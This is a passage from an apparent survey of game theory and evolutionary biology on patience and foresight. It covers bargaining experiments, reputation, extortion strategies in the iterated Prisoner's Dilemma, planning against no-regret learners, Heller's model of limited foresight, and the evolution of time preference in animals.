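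*Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024) tested the prediction with real delays. Participants bargained in a single session, but each rejection postponed their own payment by either a week or a month. The researchers assigned these delays at random and told both sides about them. Participants with weekly delays did better, as predicted, but the effects averaged less than 3.5% of the sum being divided. About half of all first proposals were equal splits.

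The researchers attribute the small effect to the appeal of equal splits, but the experiment's design also limited it. After each rejection there was a 25% chance that bargaining would end without a deal, and this risk reduced the value of future offers far more than a few weeks' delay did. For people who discount money by 50% a year, Rubinstein's formula predicts that a proposer would keep about 60% with weekly delays and about 56% with monthly delays. The observed difference of under 3.5 points is not much smaller than this predicted gap of about 4 points.

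Patience in this experiment mostly meant resisting money available immediately. When the researchers postponed everyone's payments by an extra week, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. A patient negotiator also gains little if the other side doesn't respond to that patience. In an earlier experiment that *Patience Is Power* describes, proposers learned their opponents' measured discount factors but largely ignored them.

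### Building a reputation

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once but knows everything that happened earlier. The most the long-lived player could earn by publicly committing to an action is called its Stackelberg payoff. Suppose opponents think there is at least a small chance that the player will always take the action that it would most like to commit to. Levine and Fudenberg proved that as the player's discount factor approaches 1, its guaranteed payoff approaches the Stackelberg payoff, even without a binding commitment.

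Suppose a shop earns 10 a year when it is alone in town, 5 if it shares the market with a rival, and 2 if it fights the rival with a price war. Each year a new entrepreneur decides whether to open a competing store for that year. The entrepreneur gains 1 if the shop shares the market and loses 1 if it fights. If there were only one year, the shop would share the market with an entrant, so the entrepreneur would enter. If the shop could commit to fighting, nobody would enter and it would earn 10 a year, which is its Stackelberg payoff.

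Now suppose that entrepreneurs initially see a 1% chance that the owner is someone who always fights. They enter only if they think a price war is less than 50% likely. If the shop then fights, the probability that the owner always fights at least doubles, by Bayes' rule. Six price wars therefore raise it from 1% to at least 64%, and after that nobody enters. At worst, a shop that always fights earns 2 for six years and 10 from then on, which is equivalent to a steady yearly income of

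2 + 8δ⁶

The guarantee is worth 9.5 for a discount factor of 0.99 and 7.9 for 0.95, but only 2.1 for 0.5. Below about 0.85, it is worth less than the 5 a year the shop could earn by sharing.

The threat works on short-lived entrepreneurs because the price war would start in the year they enter. The myopic shopkeeper could ignore a price war threatened for next year. A patient player can therefore deter myopic opponents only with punishments that fall within those opponents' horizon.

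Levine and Fudenberg's result assumes that both sides move at the same time. They note that it needs adjusting when one side moves first, because opponents may then be unable to tell different strategies apart. This doesn't hurt the shop, which earns 10 if nobody enters, even though nobody finds out whether it would have fought. It could hurt a builder who wants to become known for honest work, because customers who stay away never learn that the builder is honest.

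The advantage can also disappear if the opponent is patient. Suppose a rival is certain that the shop will fight this year but sees a 10% chance that it will then give up for good. A rival that can stay in town for only one year would lose 1, so it doesn't enter. A rival that can stay for decades would also lose 1 this year, but it has a 10% chance of gaining 1 in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.95, those later gains would be worth 19, so their expected value is 1.9. This is more than the loss of 1, so the rival enters. With a discount factor of 0.9, their expected value is only 0.9, and the rival stays out.

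A patient rival may also want a reputation for never leaving the market. If each side keeps fighting to convince the other that it will stay, both lose money in years of price wars, and neither is sure of getting its Stackelberg payoff.

### Extorting an opponent that adapts

Reputation works by changing what opponents believe. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found strategies that exploit even opponents who have no beliefs about whom they are playing. In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

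Press and Dyson's extortioner remembers only the last round. The version below gets three times as large a gain as its opponent, where a player's gain is its payoff minus the 1 that both get from mutual defection. The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and compares the extortioner's last move with its chance of cooperating next:

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move | Extortioner's gain minus three times the opponent's |
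|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Each change is 1/26 of the number in the last column. The extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so over a long game the changes average zero, and so must the last column. The extortioner's average gain is therefore three times its opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

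An opponent that only wants to raise its own score does best against an extortioner by always cooperating. The opponent then averages 1.91, while the extortioner averages 3.73, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson also simulated opponents that made small changes to their strategy whenever these improved their score. In these simulations, the extortioner took five times its opponent's gain. The opponent ended up cooperating fully in every run, with scores of 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the opponent.

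An opponent that expects the extortioner to react can also refuse to cooperate until it gets better terms, which lowers both players' payoffs in the meantime. This works only if the extortioner notices and can change its strategy. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a laboratory experiment in which people played against computers that used either extortionate or generous strategies. Extortion earned more than generosity when the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortioners eventually averaged more than they would have got from mutual cooperation. People probably saw little point in punishing a program that wouldn't change.

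### Why longer memory doesn't help

Press and Dyson also proved that a player gains nothing from remembering more than its opponent. Suppose one player reacts only to the last round, while a second player uses the last thousand. Many histories end in the same last round, and the first player reacts to all of them in the same way. The second player could therefore replace its varied responses to those histories with their average and get the same long-run score.

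The proof covers only a single game repeated indefinitely, and it doesn't show how a player would find the right short-memory strategy. The best strategy depends on the opponent, and a player that faces many kinds of opponents may need a long record to tell them apart. Like LeBaron's results, this result concerns memory rather than foresight.

### Extortion in evolving populations

Extortion works much less well when extortioners also have to deal with each other. Two of them can't both gain three times as much as the other unless both gain nothing, so they end up with 1 each. The table shows average scores in long games and includes tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move:

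| Strategy | Against the extortioner | Against a player who always cooperates | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 3.73 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A few extortioners can spread among players who always cooperate, because they earn 3.73 while the others earn about 3. Once extortioners are common, they mostly meet each other, and the cooperators do better. With only these two types, the population settles when four ninths are extortioners. Everyone then earns about 2.5, less than the 3 they would earn without extortioners. In a population of tit-for-tat players, extortioners earn 1 while everyone else earns 3, so they can't get established.

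An extortioner never scores lower than its opponent over a long game, but evolutionary success depends on the total score across all encounters, including those against other extortioners. Extortion is therefore not an evolutionarily stable strategy. This matters less when extortioners and their victims belong to separate groups, such as landlords and tenants, because extortioners then never play each other.

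Extortioners that adapt may also have reason to become fairer. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that this is so against "unbending" opponents, which don't give in to extortion. Tit-for-tat works somewhat like this, since it holds any extortioner to a payoff of 1 but lets a player that asks only for an equal gain earn 3.

### Planning against a learner

Many learning programs are "no-regret", meaning that over a long game their average payoff is at least about as high as if they had played their best single action in every round. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how a player should plan when it knows its opponent learns this way.

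They proved that, under mild conditions, the planner can get almost its Stackelberg payoff per round. The planner plays a fixed mix of actions to which the learner has one clearly best response. Any other response earns the learner less each time, so a learner that kept using one would build up regret. The planner therefore needs no reputation, and the learner doesn't have to understand what the planner is doing.

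In some games the planner can do even better by changing its behaviour partway through. This is a version of Deng and colleagues' example, with the planner's payoff first in each pair:

| Planner's action | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the planner commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the planner loses 2. The planner's Stackelberg payoff is therefore 0.

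Now suppose the learner always chooses the action that would have earned it the most if played in every round so far. Deng and colleagues call such learners mean-based, and several popular algorithms work roughly this way. The planner plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner plays Left during the first half, by the end of which its total would be 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Once the planner switches, Left's total falls by 1 a round and drops below Right's after 50 rounds. Middle's total rises by 1 a round but needs all 500 rounds to reach Right's. The learner therefore plays Right for the last 450 rounds, and the planner earns 900, an average of 0.9 per round over all 1,000 rounds.

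The learner still has no regret, because it earned 0 in total and no single action would have earned more. But it would have earned 450 more by replacing Right with Middle every time. A stricter kind of learner, called no-swap-regret, avoids this mistake because it also checks whether such a swap would have helped. Deng and colleagues proved that a planner can't average more than the Stackelberg payoff against such a learner. The same limit applies against any no-regret learner that has only two actions or is playing a constant-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

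A planner may also struggle to find the best commitment. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives an example in which the number of rounds needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of actions against some mean-based learners, but much more slowly against no-swap-regret learners. So although mean-based learners can be easier to exploit, the best commitment against them can take longer to find. Having several opponents can also weaken the guarantee of a Stackelberg payoff. In an example from *Playing against no-regret players* (2022), a planner facing two no-regret learners earns less than that payoff.

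Deng and colleagues' planner doesn't discount later rounds, and it knows how long the game will last. Besides being patient, it needs to know when to stop, because if the example continued past round 1,000, Middle would overtake Right and the planner would start losing 2 a round.

### Waiting for a learner to give way

In Deng and colleagues' example, the planner gives up none of its Stackelberg payoff in the first half. In other games, influencing a learner requires a sacrifice. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) tests this with an agent called FURTHER, which predicts how its opponents will learn and maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. The paper compares FURTHER with LILI, which also predicts how opponents learn but discounts later rewards, and MASAC, which assumes that opponents won't change.

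One test used the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two players want to attend the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, and both get nothing if they go to different ones. The opponent was a Q-learner, a program that estimates the value of each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. At the start, its estimate was higher for Stravinsky. FURTHER kept choosing Bach and earned nothing until the opponent's estimate for Stravinsky fell below its estimate for Bach. From then on, FURTHER earned 2 a round. LILI often settled for Stravinsky instead.

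If the agent would get 1 a round at the Stravinsky concert, waiting k rounds for 2 a round is worthwhile when 2γᵏ is greater than 1. An agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 should wait at most six rounds, and one with 0.99 up to 68. But LILI did worse than FURTHER at every discount factor the researchers tried, and its learning became unstable as the factor approached 1. Tessler and Mannor's one-legged robot had a similar problem. Part of FURTHER's advantage may therefore come from a more stable way of learning to be patient.

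FURTHER also did better in direct contests. In simulated sumo wrestling between four-legged robots, it won 60.6% of matches against LILI and 63.9% against MASAC. It also beat both in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. Matching pennies is a constant-sum game, so a no-regret learner would have held FURTHER to an average payoff of about zero in the long run. LILI and MASAC apparently failed to do this, at least for the length of the experiment.

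Waiting for the opponent to give way works only if the opponent isn't doing the same. Two agents that each held out for their own preferred concert would earn nothing until one gave in. The researchers did have FURTHER agents learn together in a game with two possible outcomes, but both agents preferred the same outcome, so this problem couldn't arise.

### When more lookahead leads to cooperation

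Kim and Riemer's team varied how agents valued later rewards, while Albarracin, Pae and colleagues varied how far ahead agents planned in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026). Active inference is a theory in which agents choose actions based on both how much they prefer the expected outcomes and how much they expect to learn. Albarracin and Pae's agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as Press and Dyson's players. Each agent weighted its partner's payoff from 0 (selfish) to 1 (caring only about its partner).

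Against tit-for-tat, agents with a weight of 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when they considered only the current round and 95% when they also considered the next one. Their average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93.

A selfish agent that looks only two rounds ahead can keep cooperating with tit-for-tat indefinitely. Suppose tit-for-tat is about to cooperate. An agent that considers only the current round defects, because defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. Over two rounds, defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6, while cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8, so an agent that looks two rounds ahead cooperates now and plans to defect next time. When the next round comes, it repeats the calculation and puts off defecting again.

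More lookahead instead reduced cooperation when partners barely responded to what the agent did. Albarracin and colleagues paired planners with partners that looked only at the current round and gave the other player's payoff the same weight as the planners did. With a weight of 0.4, both players cooperated in 53% of rounds when the planner looked one round ahead and 46% when it looked three ahead. Cooperating earned the planner little in later rounds, so looking ahead gave it no reason to cooperate. With weights of 0.5 or more, lookahead made almost no difference, because the agents already cooperated most of the time.

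These results depend partly on how the program combines future payoffs. Albarracin and colleagues summed them over all the rounds in a plan. If they had averaged them per round, longer plans would also have made the agents' choices more random, which would have been hard to separate from the effect of foresight.

The researchers set the lookahead depth themselves, so the experiment doesn't address whether evolution would favour agents that look further ahead. An agent can also earn a higher payoff against tit-for-tat without beating it. A tit-for-tat player's total is never more than 5 points behind its opponent's, or about 0.08 per round in these 60-round games. The agents that looked further ahead earned more than half a point extra per round, so their opponents gained almost as much.

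## The Prisoner's Dilemma when players can choose how far to look ahead

The economist Yuval Heller found that when competition determines how far ahead players look, those with the most foresight may not displace the others, even if foresight carries no penalty and is never wrong. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with an end date, players who notice the end only when it arrives can survive alongside players who foresee it, as long as opponents can sometimes tell which kind they face.

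### How cooperation unravels from the end

Suppose two players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In each round, both get 4 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. No rounds follow round 10, so neither player has a reason to cooperate in it, and both defect. Since they will defect in round 10 whatever happens, cooperating in round 9 brings no later reward, and they defect then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Each player therefore ends with 10 points instead of the 40 they would have earned if both had always cooperated.

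Taking one step of this argument helps only the player who takes it first. Suppose each player plans to cooperate until a chosen round and defect from then on, but starts sooner if the other defects. If both choose round 10, each earns 37 points. If one switches to round 9, that player earns 38 and the other earns 33. Once the other also switches to round 9, both earn 34. Each further step gives the first player to take it one extra point until the other follows, and then both have three points fewer than before the step.

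### Heller's model

*Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) lets players choose their foresight before the game. A player with a foresight of k steps learns the end date when k rounds remain, so a one-step player finds out in the last round and a three-step player in the third-last. The game's length is random and usually long, so players who don't yet know the end date have good reason to keep cooperating. Each player also has a chance p of seeing the opponent's foresight, perhaps from the opponent's past behaviour. Foresight here is a form of lookahead depth. Patience plays no part, because every player simply adds up the payoffs from all rounds.

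Heller found a stable population of only one-step and three-step players. The one-step players defect in the last round. The three-step players defect in the last two rounds, or the last three if they recognise the opponent as another three-step player. Everyone cooperates before that.

With the payoffs above, p = 0.5 and no cost of foresight, these are a player's earnings in the last three rounds:

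| Player and opponent | Third-last round | Second-last round | Last round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step against one-step | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| One-step against three-step | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Three-step against one-step | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Three-step against three-step: | | | | |
| neither recognises the other | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| only the player recognises the opponent | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
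| only the opponent recognises the player | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| both recognise each other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The four cases for a pair of three-step players are equally likely, so these players average 4.5 against each other. If a share x of the population looks three steps ahead, one-step players earn 9 − 4x on average and three-step players earn 10 − 5.5x. These averages are equal, at about 6.3, when x is two thirds.

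A population of one-step players would earn 9 each, but it couldn't last because a three-step newcomer would earn 10. A population of three-step players couldn't last either, because a one-step newcomer would earn 5 while the others averaged 4.5. Each type earns more than the other when it is rare, so selection pushes the population back towards the mixture.

Other levels of foresight bring no improvement. A two-step player would earn 10 against one-step players but only 4 on average against three-step players, for an overall average of 6. A ten-step player would do exactly as well as a three-step player, because defecting before the third-last round doesn't raise its score. If extra foresight carries no penalty, players who look more than three steps ahead can gradually replace some of the three-step players, but one-step players remain a third of the population. Even a small penalty for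 looking a fourth step ahead prevents this replacement. If looking three steps ahead lowered a player's score by 0.2 points more than looking one step ahead, the three-step share would fall from 67% to 53%.

### Short-sightedness as a commitment

A three-step player who recognises a one-step opponent has a good reason to wait before defecting. The opponent will still cooperate in the second-last round, so the three-step player can cooperate in the third-last round and then defect, earning 4 + 5 + 1 = 10. Defecting a round earlier would earn only 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, because the opponent would stop cooperating. A three-step player facing another three-step player has no such reason to wait, since that opponent will defect in the second-last round anyway.

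A one-step player therefore gets 5 against a three-step opponent whether or not the opponent recognises it. A three-step player in the same position averages 6.5 if the opponent doesn't recognise it and 2.5 if it does. Visible short-sightedness works as a commitment because the one-step player doesn't know that the end is so close, so it can't plan to defect in the second-last round. An opponent who sees this cooperates for one more round. The myopic shopkeeper was safe from a threat about next year for much the same reason.

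A three-step player wouldn't get the same protection by copying the one-step player's moves. Opponents who recognised its foresight would still expect it to defect in the second-last round and would defect first. A far-sighted agent therefore can't match a myopic one here just by imitating it, because opponents react to the foresight itself. This disadvantage arises even without the forecasting errors that Geanakoplos and Gray blamed for the failures of long lookahead.

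The three-step player still beats a one-step player 10 to 5 in every direct contest. As with extortion, winning these contests isn't enough to take over a population in which three-step players also have to play each other.

An older explanation for cooperation in games with a known end also relies on commitment. In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that players may cooperate until near the end if each thinks the other might be committed to tit-for-tat. Heller points out that a player who is actually committed earns less than the others in that model. One-step players in the stable mixture, by contrast, earn as much as the other players.

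### How often players must recognise each other

The mixture is stable only if players recognise each other neither too rarely nor too often. If mutual cooperation pays A, mutual defection pays 1, a lone defector gets A + 1 and foresight is free, Heller requires

A / (A − 1)² < p < (A − 1) / A

For A = 4, p must be between 4/9 and 3/4, so the example's 0.5 is inside the range but near its lower end. The range widens as cooperation becomes more valuable. For A = 10 it runs from 0.12 to 0.9, while for A below about 3.15 no value of p satisfies both conditions.

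When p is too low, opponents seldom notice that a player is short-sighted, so short-sightedness gives that player little protection. With A = 4 and p = 0.4, one-step and three-step players would earn the same only if 83% of the population looked three steps ahead. But a three-step player who couldn't identify an opponent would then do better to defect in the third-last round. Defecting there gains 1 point against another three-step player and loses 3 against a one-step player, for an average gain of 0.83 − 0.5 = 0.33. Once three-step players defect early against opponents they can't identify, one-step players lose the extra round of cooperation that kept them competitive.

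When p is too high, players again have a reason to defect before their opponents do. Consider a four-step player with p = 0.8 who recognises a three-step opponent. Defecting in the fourth-last round gains 1 point if the opponent has also recognised the player, because the opponent was going to defect in the next round anyway. It loses 3 points if the opponent hasn't. The average gain is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the four-step player defects early, which gives others a reason to look still further ahead.

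Short-sightedness also has to be hard to fake. If any player could freely pretend to have any level of foresight, the only equilibrium would be for everyone to defect in every round, because far-sighted players could pass as short-sighted ones and then defect a little earlier. Heller also sketches a version in which players can put effort into disguising their foresight and detecting that of others. Under some conditions a similar mixture remains stable, with three-step players putting effort into looking like one-step players and the real one-step players putting in none. This matters when applying the model in practice, since agents that benefit from looking short-sighted have an incentive to fake it.

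### Populations that don't cooperate early

The model has many other stable populations. In one, everyone looks one step ahead and always defects. Heller also proved that a population in which everyone has the same level of foresight can be stable, whatever that level is. Its members can repeat almost any fixed pattern of cooperating and defecting until they learn the end date. They keep out players with different foresight by treating those they recognise worse.

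The mixture of one-step and three-step players is the only stable outcome if players must also cooperate as long as the end is far enough away and nobody has defected. They must do so even when one of them has an unusual level of foresight, which rules out the discrimination that supports the other populations. The uniqueness result also requires A to be above 3, games to be long enough and the penalty for extra foresight to be fairly small.

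Heller defends the restriction partly by showing how easily cooperators can invade a population that always defects. If a game has a 99% chance of continuing after each round and A = 4, a pair of cooperating newcomers gains about 300 points over a pair of defectors, while a newcomer who meets a defector loses only 1 point. Cooperators can therefore spread once they make up about 0.33% of the population. Longer games lower this threshold, which makes early cooperation more plausible, but the newcomers still have to arrive in a large enough group.

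The restriction to this kind of game matters more. The mixture depends on foresight lowering the total that players earn, as it does in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a visible end. Heller expects similar results if players also play other games, provided games of this kind are common enough. In chess, foresight can't lower the total, because the total is fixed.

### Assuming limited foresight

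Limited foresight is an outcome in Heller's model, but other economists have taken it as given and asked how it changes behaviour. In *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001), players in an indefinitely repeated game correctly forecast a limited number of coming rounds. Their view of later rounds is vague, and the model represents it as a random state of mind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such players may cooperate in every round, but they can't settle into always defecting. Players with unlimited foresight can, because defecting is the best reply to someone who will always defect.

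Jehiel and Heller mean different things by short-sightedness. According to Heller, a player of Jehiel's kind who looks only one step ahead would usually defect even against a reciprocating opponent, because what it expects to happen afterwards doesn't depend on its current move. Heller's one-step player expects the opponent to keep reciprocating, so it cooperates until the last round. How short-sighted agents behave therefore depends on what they assume about the rounds beyond their horizon, as well as on how far ahead they look.

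*Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) also takes players' foresight as given, but lets them be unsure how far ahead their opponents can see. The model can explain behaviour in bargaining experiments that full foresight doesn't. Neither Jehiel nor Rampal asks whether competition would favour players with longer foresight, so their models don't show that limited foresight would survive.

### The evolution of strategic reasoning

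In a related group of models, evolution acts on how deeply players reason about each other. In the level-k model, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Depth of reasoning differs from lookahead depth, because players can reason about each other's thinking even in a game with one move. But each step of backward induction requires a player to predict how the other will reason about the rounds ahead, so the two often go together.

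Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, found that lower levels of reasoning often survive. In Hawk-Dove, two players compete for a prize, and the best choice is to fight an opponent who yields and yield to one who fights. If level 1 fights, level 2 yields and level 3 fights, like level 1. The rarer choice has the higher payoff, so no level can take over. In games where everyone gains by making the same choice, all levels above 0 choose alike, so reasoning beyond level 1 brings no advantage. Mohlin left out the effort of thinking, and including it would help the lower levels further.

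Deeper reasoning does win in some of Mohlin's games, including the Traveler's Dilemma. In that game, two players each name a number. Both receive the lower number, with a bonus added for the player who named it and a penalty subtracted for the other. Players at each level of reasoning undercut those one level below, and the highest levels take over if players can't recognise each other's level. Lower levels can survive if higher levels can recognise them and players of the same level recognise each other, because two equally sophisticated players then both name the lowest number and earn very little. Recognition protects less sophisticated players here much as it does in Heller's model.

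Some less sophisticated players survive by luck. Dale Stahl's 1993 model, which Mohlin describes, includes players who cannot reason about others at all and always make the same choice. Those whose fixed choice happens to be right can do as well as players who work it out, and better if the reasoning itself lowers a player's payoff.

In *The Survival Value of Assuming Others to be Rational*, Stennek (2000) studied players who rule out actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. He proved that this kind of rationality survives selection only if a player who drops a bad action shifts its probability to the actions that beat it. Suppose that actions A, B and C currently give payoffs of 2, 3 and 0, and that B is always better than A. A player who chooses among all three at random averages 1.67. One who drops A and chooses B two thirds of the time averages 2, but one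 who drops A and splits its choices evenly between B and C averages only 1.5, which is less than it would get by choosing at random among all three.

*The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) makes the clearest case for sophistication. In its model, players move in turn, and each knows its own preferences but not the others'. New outcomes keep appearing, so players often face games they haven't seen before. Naive players learn how to play each game separately. Sophisticated players infer other players' preferences from their past choices and use these to predict their moves in new games.

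Sophisticated players can learn much faster than naive ones. With two players, two choices at each move and 20 possible outcomes, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 ways of assigning outcomes to the four endings. A sophisticated player only needs to learn which outcome the second mover prefers in each of the 190 possible pairs. Robalino and Robson proved that if new outcomes arrive at an intermediate rate, players who combine this knowledge with backward induction eventually take over, even if their sophistication puts them at a small disadvantage. If new outcomes arrived too quickly, no player could learn fast enough, and if they arrived slowly enough, even naive players could learn every game.

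Simulated tournaments in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* support the same conclusion. Fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat did very badly when the games varied, and agents that could infer others' beliefs and desires had a clear advantage.

These results are compatible with Heller's because Robalino and Robson's players cannot single out a sophisticated opponent and treat it differently. They meet at random in large populations and see only how each population has behaved as a whole, so sophistication brings no strategic disadvantage. Their games also keep changing, whereas Heller's players face the same game every time. Foresight should therefore be most valuable to agents that face new situations among strangers, and least valuable to agents that repeatedly face a familiar dilemma with opponents who know how they think.

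Some reasoning can evolve without novelty. *Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara et al., 2024) models the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing sum. Backward induction implies that the first player should take the money immediately. In the model, limited reasoning evolved when players sometimes made reasoning mistakes and could be tempted by larger future gains. The mistakes evolved together with a tendency towards optimism.

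### What people do when they know the end date

Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had 35 students play 25 games of ten rounds each for money. The students sat in separate rooms and changed opponents after every game. They took a while to learn to cooperate. In the third game, only 4 of 18 pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then, after one player defected, both defected in every remaining round. In the last five games, 96% of pairs played this way, counting those who cooperated throughout.

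After learning to cooperate, the students began to defect earlier. The average round in which they planned their first defection fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th. The students played in small groups, whose averages ranged from 5.5 to 9.0 by the end. Three students refused on principle to defect first.

Selten and Stoecker explained the shift as simple learning. Players whose opponents had defected first often planned to defect one round earlier next time, while players who had defected first sometimes planned to wait one round longer. In simulations of a large population, small differences in these tendencies could determine whether cooperation survived. With one set of values, almost all first defections shifted from the last three rounds to the first three when the chance that a player would defect earlier after an opponent had defected first rose from 35.5% to 35.6%.

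Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five other experiments and ran a new one with games of four or eight rounds. People again learned to cooperate up to some round and then defect, and with experience that round slowly became earlier. In the eight-round games with the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, the most common round for a first defection after round 1 came about one round earlier every ten games. In simulations of further play, some cooperation remained in these games after 1,000 repetitions, while in the other versions it soon fell below 10%.

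It is less clear that limited foresight explains the cooperation. Heller cites as evidence a 2002 study in which Eric Johnson and colleagues tracked what information people looked up while bargaining. But Embrey and colleagues designed four-round and eight-round games in which players needed about the same confidence in their opponents for cooperation to be worthwhile. If people cooperated because they couldn't reason back from a distant end, they should have cooperated more in the longer game, but first-round cooperation was mostly between 40% and 60% in both.

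The gradual move towards earlier defection also doesn't count strongly against Heller's mixture. Selten and Stoecker's students didn't know whom they were playing, so they had almost no way to recognise a short-sighted opponent before the game began. That corresponds to p near zero, where Heller's model has no stable population that cooperates early. A better test would show players how late their opponents had defected in earlier games, and check whether players with a record of defecting late got an extra round of cooperation.

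## Foraging animals and the evolution of impatience

In Heller's Prisoner's Dilemma, short-sighted players survive because of how opponents treat them, but animals are often short-sighted even when they feed alone. According to *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task* (Blanchard and Hayden, 2015), animals in laboratory tests generally act as if a delay of a few seconds halves the value of a reward. This is puzzling because natural selection favours animals that leave the most descendants over many generations, and impatient animals often get less food than they could.

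But selection for long-run success doesn't have to produce minds that plan far ahead. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012) point out in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* that birds are typically less likely to be killed by predators than ground-dwelling mammals of similar size, and that they invest more in maintaining their bodies and raising their young. This can evolve without any bird estimating its life expectancy. Similarly, a simple rule about the next meal can bring in the most food over a lifetime if it suits the places where an animal usually feeds.

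### What waiting costs

Suppose an animal can eat 2 units of food today or 4 units in ten days. If it has a 10% risk each day of losing the later meal, that meal is worth 4 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.4 units, so it should eat today. If the daily risk is 5%, the later meal is worth about 2.4 units and the animal should wait. The risk might come from a rival that takes the food or a predator that interrupts the meal.

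Waiting also takes time that the animal could spend feeding elsewhere. Fawcett, McNamara and Houston, in *When is it adaptive to be patient?*, combine the two costs. If R is the size of the meal, D the delay in days, q the daily chance that the meal remains available and g the amount the animal could gather elsewhere each day, the meal is worth

R × qᴰ − gD

With a 5% daily risk, an animal that could gather 0.1 units a day elsewhere would give up 1 unit by waiting ten days. That lowers the value of the later meal from 2.4 to 1.4 units, so the animal should again eat today.

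These drawbacks of waiting are real, but they seem too small to explain the impatience animals show in the laboratory. Risk alone would halve the value of food in two seconds only if an animal had a 29% chance of losing it each second. Stevens and Stephens (2010), in *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity*, doubt that interruptions in nature are nearly frequent enough. They also cite experiments in which interruptions did not make birds or people more impatient.

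### Mortality and population growth

Selection acts on how animals trade offspring now against offspring later in life. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev explain why earlier offspring count for more in a growing population. Suppose a population doubles every year. One offspring born this year becomes two by next year, so a parent that waits needs two offspring next year to keep up. If the parent has only an 80% chance of surviving until then, it needs to average 2.5 offspring when it does survive.

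Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, derive the general result. If the population grows by a factor φ each year and each individual survives the year with probability S, one offspring now is worth φ/S offspring a year later. The evolved discount rate is therefore

ln(φ/S) = ln φ + (−ln S)

which is the population growth rate plus the mortality rate. People don't have to calculate this. Those whose appetites happen to produce the right trade-offs leave the most descendants.

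However, the predicted discount rate is lower than the measured rates. Estimates based on modern hunter-gatherers put yearly mortality during human evolution at 1% for ten-year-olds and 4% for sixty-year-olds, and average population growth was close to zero. The predicted rate is therefore 1% to 4% a year, but Robson and Samuelson cite measured rates as high as 12% to 20%, and the Danish savers' choices implied even higher rates.

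Disasters that strike everyone at once could narrow this gap. A famine that lowers survival equally at every age slows population growth, but it doesn't change the relative value of early and late offspring. The evolved discount rate can therefore be higher than long-run growth plus average mortality. Hunter-gatherer groups today often grow by more than 2% a year, and occasional crashes may have kept the long-run average near zero. Adding 2% to the mortality figures gives a discount rate of 3% to 6%, which is still well below 12%.

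An earlier model in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (Rogers, 1994) relied on the kinship argument that Hanson also makes, in which a payoff halves in value with each generation of delay. Rogers compared resources a mother uses now with resources her daughter will use at the same age, and arrived at a discount rate of about 2% a year.

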